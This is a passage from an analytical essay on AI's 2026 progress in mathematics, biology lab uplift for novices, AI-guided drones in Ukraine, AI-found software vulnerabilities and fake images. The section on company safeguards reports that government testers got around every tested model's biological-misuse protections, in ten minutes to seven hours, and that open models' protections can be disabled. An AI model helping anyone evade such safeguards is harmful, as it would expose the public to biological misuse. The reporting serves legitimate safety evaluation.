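People are better judges but too slow to provide this much feedback. The Remote Labor Index evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per product, so a million judgments would take them 190,000 hours. Human checking is more practical when the goal is to use the finished work. At Fable 5's success rate, people would spend about 72 minutes checking for each acceptable product, far less than the 11.5 hours a professional took on the median project. However, the evaluators had a professional's version for comparison, which a client would not have.

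### The mathematics of 2026

A computer can completely check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A person only has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the AI risk researcher djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months in 2026. That exceeds the total for 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Of the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved seven of these, and AI, or people working with it, resolved the other 88, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution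 of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem, was among the last resolved. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal models.

One possible explanation was that AI was suited to a narrow class of problems. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician, as AI's greatest mathematical successes, and mathematicians were studying what made those problems unusual. Within four months, AI had proved results across most broad areas of mathematics.

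According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against another suspicion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples. The suspicion was plausible because a single exception disproves a general claim, and a computer can search for one and test it quickly.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and in October 2026 published 372 results, including 78 counterexamples. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and most of the others settled special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems and made publishable progress on about 9%.

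Both rates are lower than Fable 5's 15.8% on freelance projects. The comparison isn't fair, because professionals had finished every freelance project and nobody had solved any of the mathematical problems, but it does show why checking matters. OpenAI could discard more than 3,600 failures and publish the rest, and few people minded the failures, but someone who ordered all 240 freelance products would have to open every one to find the 38 good ones.

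The failures were also fairly cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures.

### Invention or verification?

The mathematical results suggest that models can invent things, even though AI metaphors are so alike. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative." Both solutions used a technique that Sauer had applied in earlier papers, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field. Sauer could hardly imagine two problems further apart. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers.

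Much of human mathematics carries known techniques into new areas, so if that is only recombination, as a skeptic may rightly say of the AI results, the same is true of much human work. Sauer cites the common view that mathematicians have a few tricks they use repeatedly. The results are weaker evidence that AI can invent whole new theories, because OpenAI asked its model to solve problems, not to produce theories.

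Verification explains why the same kind of system can be so original in one field and so predictable in another. When most attempts are ordinary and a few are brilliant, a reliable checker can pick out the brilliant ones, but without one the user gets a typical attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns that contains only 1 and −1, in which any two different rows match in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search, but a computer can check a proposed answer in less than a second by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

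Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the results and repaired 14. That error rate is low compared with that of the AI judge of freelance work, which was wrong most of the times it accepted work by GPT-5.5. Written proofs seem to be easier to judge than creative products even without a proof checker, partly because the whole argument is on the page. An agent judging a building or a game has to operate software that it still handles poorly. Better computer skills could therefore raise scores on the Remote Labor Index even if nobody finds a way to automate judgments of taste.

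Fiction also shows that AI can do well without an automatic check. A large collection of one author's work was enough to reverse the experts' preferences. Logos and sound effects, among the agents' earliest successes in freelance work, have no automatic check either. Good examples can replace an automatic check when the client wants something similar to them, but they help less when the client wants something new.

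A proof checker doesn't help choose what to prove. People had posed the famous problems, some more than a century earlier, and decided that they mattered. Epoch's models were weak at this sort of judgment, since they struggled to find the important results even in their own research. People may also have trouble using so many answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Aaronson expects much of the value of the October results to come only once mathematicians or other AI models understand the ideas and apply them elsewhere.

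The difference between AI's results in mathematics and in freelance work seems to depend more on how easily the work can be checked than on how much invention it requires. Agents' trouble using software explains much of the rest. If so, AI should take over the parts of creative jobs that people can write tests for before it takes over the others. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, while Fable 5.1's more ambitious graphic was too cluttered to use. Among the freelance projects, a floor plan that has to match a client's measurements should become routine sooner than a one-minute cartoon that has to make viewers trust a tree-care company.

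## Biology laboratories: how far AI advice helps beginners

Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, unlike writing a proof or generating a picture, so AI's weakness at physical tasks might help prevent a catastrophe. How much it helps depends on why beginners with good written instructions still fail.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. In a classic study in the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins looked at British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had personal contact with someone who had already built one. By analogy, a language model trained on every biology paper can pass on only what biologists managed to write down.

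Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse wouldn't require it. They also point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. That shows many people can learn these skills, but most of those graduates had teachers and a well-equipped laboratory.

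AI might do part of a teacher's job. A beginner can photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on such questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first gave better answers than human experts in mid-2025. But a good answer helps only if the beginner asks the right question and can act on the reply, so the best evidence of how much AI helps beginners comes from trials in real laboratories.

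### Eight weeks without a teacher

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In it, 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five harmless tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

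Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. Staff gave everyone safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

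The three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial can't reproduce by itself. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three tasks. The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the intervals are calculated from the number of successes in each group.

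| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
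| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results suggest a smaller benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The team also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the main measure.

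Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at assembling DNA and at producing the virus had been independent, only 2–3% of each group would have managed both. More than 5% of each group did, so the average is a poor measure of what the most capable beginners can do.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial rules out a large benefit for beginners like these, working for eight weeks with models from mid-2025. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The predicted difference of 15 percentage points is well above the upper limit of 7 in the table.

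However, AI could still have doubled a beginner's chances. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If many people attempt something difficult, doubling a low success rate doubles the number who succeed, even though the rate rises by only a few percentage points.

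Five beginners completed all three core tasks using the internet but no AI. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI testing group METR (2026), considers this baseline one of the main findings because experts had disagreed about how much beginners could do.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real project. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did each stage separately instead of building on their own results. The trial may also have somewhat understated AI's usefulness, because participants couldn't study between sessions and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph.

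Two smaller laboratory trials add little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. A gap at least that large in AI's favor would arise by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but its account of the attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck. Anthropic ran a trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, according to a list of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier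 Language Models* (2026).

### Why models do so much better on written tests

The laboratory results surprised experts because models were already doing so well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written with 57 expert virologists, about practical laboratory problems, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

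Beginners also do much better on written tests when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. AISI found that AI multiplied the odds of a non-expert writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure by 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

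The study of written tasks used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Active Site's trial, so older models can't explain the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory. Part of the gap arises because experts write the test questions, including the relevant facts and using the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not notice a problem or may describe it badly. Beginners are also less able to recognize a bad answer. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can ruin the steps that follow, while on a test it loses one mark.

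The pattern of failures doesn't fit well with tacit knowledge as an explanation for the rest. The trial's designers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging the cells' health by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video may convey some of what text can't.

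Assembling DNA was much harder, although participants could do the first step, choosing which pieces to join, entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

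If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the people who actually did, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly were probably also better at laboratory work. Still, bad advice seems to have prevented a good part of the benefit AI could have provided.

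This matters for predictions because AI advice can improve faster than beginners' manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Their analysis suggests that a new trial would find a larger effect. It doesn't show that beginners with those models would succeed, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed.

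Models have also been wrong about laboratory equipment. While preparing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, although people complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

It is also unclear whether using AI more helps. AISI reports that in its internal studies, beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no completion rates, and more motivated participants may have both asked the model more questions and worked harder. In Active Site's trial, heavy users of AI were not clearly better at growing cells than light users.

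### Protein designs that still needed a laboratory

A person who already has a laboratory can benefit from AI differently, by testing designs it produces. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could use reasoning and code to design new proteins, each intended to bind to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

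An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. In practice, successes probably cluster on the easier targets. The laboratory also has to run its tests to learn which designs work. Binding is only an early step toward a drug, which must also be safe and effective in the body.

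Anthropic has reported higher rates, though the two companies' rates aren't directly comparable because some targets are much easier to bind than others. Its Claude models produced designs that bound 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the setup (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Anthropic gives 10–15% as the typical rate in the field.

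As in mathematics and programming, AI does best at laboratory work whose results are easy to measure. To test whether models could improve a laboratory technique, OpenAI picked a standard reaction for joining DNA that takes place in one tube and has a clear measure of success. Experiments on living cells are less predictable.

### Laboratories that run themselves

If machines could do the physical work, a user's lack of skill would matter less. Laboratory automation avoids many of the problems household robots face, because the instruments stay in place and the containers are standard.

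One recent example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where a user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). In demonstrations, AutoDNA improved a process for making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA, and read the message back.

People still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare the chemicals, refill supplies, deal with several equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The experiments therefore still relied on tacit knowledge, but the staff supplied it instead of the user. They used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show that beginners could use such a laboratory for dangerous work, or how much it would help them.

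Models may be able to take over more of the planning. Sequitur Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Without human guidance, the model had to design experiments with harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and simulated results can overstate real-world performance, as they do for household robots.

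Some laboratories already run experiments ordered over the internet, so a customer may never touch the equipment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that this makes sophisticated experiments easier for non-experts, and that current biosecurity policy doesn't address the risk. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI agents connected to such laboratories may let untrusted people run experiments without hands-on skill.

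A beginner who orders an experiment would not need the skill to perform it, but would still need a company to accept the order. The company can check who the customer is and what the experiment would produce, so protection would depend on how good those checks are. Matching orders against known dangerous sequences may miss new dangerous ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* therefore proposes that a separate AI system predict what the requested molecule would do, and stop the order for human review if the risk is too high. Such predictions will sometimes be wrong, as the protein designs that failed to bind suggest, so a cautious system would also stop some harmless research.

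### How companies treat the evidence

OpenAI takes precautions before it has proof that its models help beginners. Its safety framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. When the company released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would take a precautionary approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, including the smallest. OpenAI said that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, also met the High threshold but not the next one, "Critical."

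A High rating is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards, but only weak evidence that beginners can now do dangerous laboratory work. The precaution seems sensible because the trials can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI advice, and the models they tested are already out of date.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length from the November 2026 assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which included new tests. OpenAI gave two leading pandemic scientists a version of the model without safeguards and asked them to test whether it would come up with new threats. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation." This is reassuring about new threats, but a person copying a known one would not need the model to invent anything. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in Sequitur's simulated laboratory,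 so even a high score would have no agreed meaning.

Anthropic's 2025 results varied with the type of test. In a trial without laboratory work, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. The company's laboratory trial that year found no evidence of uplift, but with eight participants it was too small to contradict the other result.

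The company Reflection ran a small trial to measure how much risk releasing its Beam model would add (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Beginners had five hours to write a plan with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge one release, but if every company compares its model with the last one, the total risk can grow a lot even though no single release seems to add much. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial didn't measure laboratory skill.

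Safeguards are another difference between trials and real use. Active Site turned the filters off, while people using public models have to get past them. AISI's testers took 10 minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get around those of another model released six months later. But they succeeded with every system they tested, and anyone who downloads an open model can disable many of its protections. Refusal rates also vary among protected models. In pre-release tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse over 90% (SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

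Laboratory trials are too slow to inform each release. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four leading models while participants were still working. The coauthor who wrote for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict laboratory results. They also want trials with experts, who may gain more from AI because they can spot its mistakes but are harder to recruit. In November 2026, Reflection said its laboratory trials of more capable models were at an early stage.

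## Drones, software attacks and fake images: harm that tolerates failure

Only nine of the 153 beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial completed all three core tasks. A laboratory with that completion rate could not stay in business, but someone who wants to cause harm may need only one success. How much failure people can tolerate depends on the consequences of each failure and who bears them.

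### Break-even rates for chores and attacks

Suppose a household robot saves its owner 10 cents' worth of time with each glass it puts away, but breaks a $5 glass each time it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, it is worth using only if 0.10p is greater than 5(1 − p), so p must be above 98%. Now suppose an army sends $500 drones at trucks worth $100,000, losing the drone whether or not it hits. The attacks destroy more than they cost as long as p is above 0.5%. The robot has to be far more reliable because its owner pays for the damage when it fails, whereas the army loses only the drone.

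An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Solving for k gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen chance of success.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 2 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

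A robot that succeeds at doing the dishes 10% of the time is still useless, just as it was at 1%, but the same improvement in an attacker's success rate would cut the cost per success by about nine-tenths. Tests of whether a system is good enough to sell could therefore miss the improvements that matter most for misuse.

### When repetition stops working

Many attackers can't keep trying, because a failure may expose them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability q. Each attempt then leads to capture with probability (1 − p)q. If the attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are caught, their chance of succeeding is p/(p + (1 − p)q).

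| Success rate per attempt | No risk of capture | 10% risk per failure | 50% risk per failure | Certain capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Even a modest risk of capture greatly reduces an unreliable attacker's chance of success. Someone who succeeds in 1% of attempts would eventually succeed if failure never led to arrest, but has only a 9% chance if one failure in ten does. Soldiers in an open war are near the left of the table because the enemy already knows who is attacking, while a saboteur inside a factory is much further to the right.

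Repetition also helps much less when failures share a cause. In Ukraine, the most important shared cause has been radio jamming.

### One drone team's record

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view drones, small quadcopters that a pilot in video goggles steers into a target. By Jajcay's count, 43% of flights hit the target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and about 10% reached the target but didn't explode. The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference.

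The drones were less useful than the 43% figure suggests. Most flights went to targets that another weapon, often a mortar, had already hit. A mortar shell cost less than $100, while a drone flight cost about $500. Only a single-digit percentage of missions did something no other weapon could have done. These figures come from one team on one part of the front, but Jajcay had no product to sell and so no commercial reason to exaggerate how well the drones worked.

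If the flights had been independent, nine drones sent at one target would have had a 99% chance of at least one hit. But suppose a jammer near the target runs throughout 31% of attacks and makes every drone fail. The chance of a hit then can't exceed 69%, however many drones the team sends.

### Strike rates with and without guidance

Software that steers the drone on its final approach can remove much of this shared cause, because the drone no longer needs a radio link. The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington research institute that interviewed dozens of soldiers, officials and manufacturers.

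| | Pilot steers to the end | Software steers the final approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights that hit | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones per target | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Cost per hit | About $3,300 | About $800 |

The last row is calculated from the midpoints of the success rates, Jajcay's figure of $500 per flight, and an extra $100 for the guidance module, which is the top of the price range one manufacturer gave CSIS. The first two rows are consistent, since eight unguided drones with a 15% success rate have a 73% chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single guided drone.

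These estimates come from interviews, some with people who make the guidance systems. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, so the benefit for them would be closer to a doubling than the fivefold increase in the table. Jajcay's figures also suggest a smaller benefit. If guidance had saved every flight lost to enemy jamming, and those flights had then done as well as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. Guidance can also correct a pilot's poor aim, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

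Guided drones were rare when CSIS gathered its figures. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 guided ones that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the widespread use of guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Axe thinks Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time but that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

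The best-documented example from 2026 is the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometers. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, cites analysts' assessment that drones of this class made 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. These two numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the periods differ, the drones have other targets, and analysts can count only the strikes they learn of. A Russian Telegram channel puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. It is unclear how the channel arrived at that figure. It has little reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon, but it may want to alarm Russian commanders into acting.

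Drones with low success rates have also done a great deal of damage. Ukrainian drones struck more than 800,000 targets in 2025, according to officials cited in Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine built close to three million first-person-view drones that year. That is very roughly one target for every four drones, though the 800,000 includes strikes by other types of drone.

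Long-range drones do even worse against well-defended sites. Only about 10% get through, according to a study by the British defense institute RUSI, summarized in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine often chooses sites with flammable materials, where a few hits can cause much wider damage. If each drone had an independent 10% chance of hitting, 20 drones would have an 88% chance of at least one hit. The true chance could be lower, since one alert air-defense crew may shoot down many drones in the same raid.

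### What the software does and what people decide

"AI drone" suggests more independence than most of these weapons have. In a typical short-range attack, people and software divide the work as follows:

1. A pilot flies the drone toward the target area by radio.

2. The pilot finds a target in the video, selects it and hands over control.

3. A small computer on the drone tracks the target from one image to the next and steers toward it. At a test that NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes, the pilot let go of the controls and the drone followed a moving car by itself. On that model, the software takes over for the last 500 meters.

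4. The pilot may still be able to make small corrections, but the attack can continue if the link fails.

According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect only the area within about 200 to 300 meters of a valuable target, so the drone can lock on and complete the handover before it comes within their range.

On longer flights, software also does some of the navigation. According to Ukraine's defense ministry, the drone's computer finds its position without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and other features in its camera images with stored satellite pictures (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike*, 2026). People still plan these attacks in detail. One operator told CSIS that a mission plan runs to 15 or 20 pages.

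*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that people kept control of decisions to kill, and that units using software to coordinate several drones usually flew only three to eight at once. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) similarly concluded that drones could carry out tasks they had been trained for but still needed an operator for work such as identifying targets.

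Human control over targeting may not last. Janes says the Hornet's system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, though that doesn't show how often Ukraine uses it without a person's approval. The head of The Fourth Law, which makes the drone in NPR's test, said such software can also choose a target. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

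An army that wants to spare civilians needs software that chooses targets to be much more reliable than software that only follows a target a person has chosen. If the software mistakes an ambulance for a tank, the people inside are killed, whereas missing a tank only wastes a drone. An attacker who doesn't care about such mistakes could let software choose targets much sooner. But keeping a human pilot doesn't guarantee restraint. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian drone pilots, who can see what they are about to hit, have attacked civilians so often that people call it a "human safari."

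### Why flying into a truck is easier than picking up a cup

The drones' guidance systems run on small, cheap computers, while robots with far more computing power still drop objects. Part of the reason is that a drone meets few obstacles in the air and can correct its course with every new image, so an early error matters little if the target stays in view. The task is also short and involves following only one object.

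The bigger difference is that a robot has to pick up a cup without dropping or crushing it, while a drone touches its target only once, to destroy it. One Ukrainian system in CSIS's report is accurate to about 90 centimeters, which is good enough to hit a truck but not to pick up a cup. Even guided drones often can't hit a chosen part of a tank, and soldiers accept a strike within a "reasonable" distance.

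Military ground robots show that the difficulty comes from the task, whatever the robot's purpose. Kostiuk and colleagues report that most ground robots in Ukraine still need at least some human control, and that debris and wrecked equipment keep changing the terrain, which makes it hard to train software to drive on it. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely, so the attack was weak evidence of what their software could do.

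### A hundred thousand software flaws

An attack on software needs no drone or robot. An attacker can often install a copy of the target program and practice on it in private, so early failures do the attacker little harm and alert nobody. Once an attack works, trying it on a thousand computers takes hardly more effort than trying it on one.

AI has made it much easier to find flaws that attackers could use. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new reports to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's search program, Glasswing, accounts for only about 0.5% of them, so a great many other people must be searching this way too.

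The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but if that share applies equally to both years, the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from about 670 to about 1,400. The share also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed or how much damage they do. A single vulnerability in a popular program can do more damage than a thousand in programs that hardly anyone runs.

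Google's figures also show a rise. Its analysts found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the increase as almost 100%, perhaps because that figure compares different periods. Google's counts imply that attackers exploited well under 1% of flaws, so Google must define exploitation more narrowly than VulnCheck does. VulnCheck's steady share implies that exploitation has roughly doubled, in step with the number of flaws, while Google's counts suggest slower growth.

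After finding a software flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, find computers running the faulty version, and get past any other defenses, all before the owners install a fix. Many flaws aren't worth this effort. In July, about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered were known to have been exploited, and a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

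Published attack code can also give a false impression of the danger. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's staff review code that people post online as proof that a flaw is exploitable. They most often reject a posting because it contains no attack code, and AI-written fakes have become common for prominent flaws.

Reporting a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the software's makers can fix it. But attackers can also study the fix to find the flaw. Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who quickly use flaws that are already public, and think AI may be helping them do so. If an organization installs the fix in time, every attempt to exploit that flaw fails for the same reason, however often the attacker tries. Organizations that are slow to update face the most danger.

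### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people expected attackers to exploit them before defenders could fix them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

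SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The break-ins show that the attack worked under favorable conditions, but not how often it would have worked on real websites, many of which were patched or otherwise protected.

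The lack of reports over five days is only moderate evidence that little damage occurred, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. Even without a wave of attacks, the flaw disrupted work, since websites restricted their own services and engineers had to drop other tasks to install the fixes. But it did not lead to immediate catastrophe, even though the affected software was behind most of the web.

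### Pictures that have to convince only briefly

A forger can avoid most of the remaining weaknesses of image generators by choosing an easy subject and discarding the bad pictures. Viewers may also look at the result for only a few seconds. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by about 0.3%. The picture had visible errors, including a fence that merged into the building. Officials denied the explosion and the market recovered within minutes, but too late for anyone who had sold shares during the dip.

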